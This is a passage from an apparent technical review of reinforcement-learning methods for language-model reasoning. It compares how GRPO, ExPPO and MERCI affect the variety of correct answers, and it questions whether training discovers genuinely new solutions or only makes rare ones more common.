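ExPPO's coin task measures variety directly, because each question has several correct answers. With Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO and ExPPO were about equally accurate, at 98.4% and 97.7%. Over 128 attempts per question, the ExPPO model found an average of 6.0 different correct answers and the GRPO model found 5.4. However, rewarding rare answers does not always work. Jin and colleagues also tested an existing method that gives extra credit to unlikely correct answers, and its coverage in mathematics was 37.8%, no better than plain GRPO's. The survey *Reward Modeling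 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), on the other hand, describes methods that promote rarely seen answers and also improve accuracy.

The best evidence that training produces new solutions is MERCI's result on the 2025 AIME, where the model solved 18 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 before training. But if the untrained model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has only a 40% chance of solving it within 256. Training may have only made rare solutions more common. Showing that a solution is new would take many thousands of attempts by the untrained model on the same problem.

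The formulas also make MERCI and ExPPO unlikely to find new solutions to the hardest questions. When the reward is yes-or-no and every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero. MERCI caps its bonus at half the size of the advantage, and ExPPO multiplies its correction by that size, so both add nothing until ordinary sampling produces a correct answer. These questions most resemble a deep DeepSea grid, where the agent needs a reason to try something before any attempt has succeeded.
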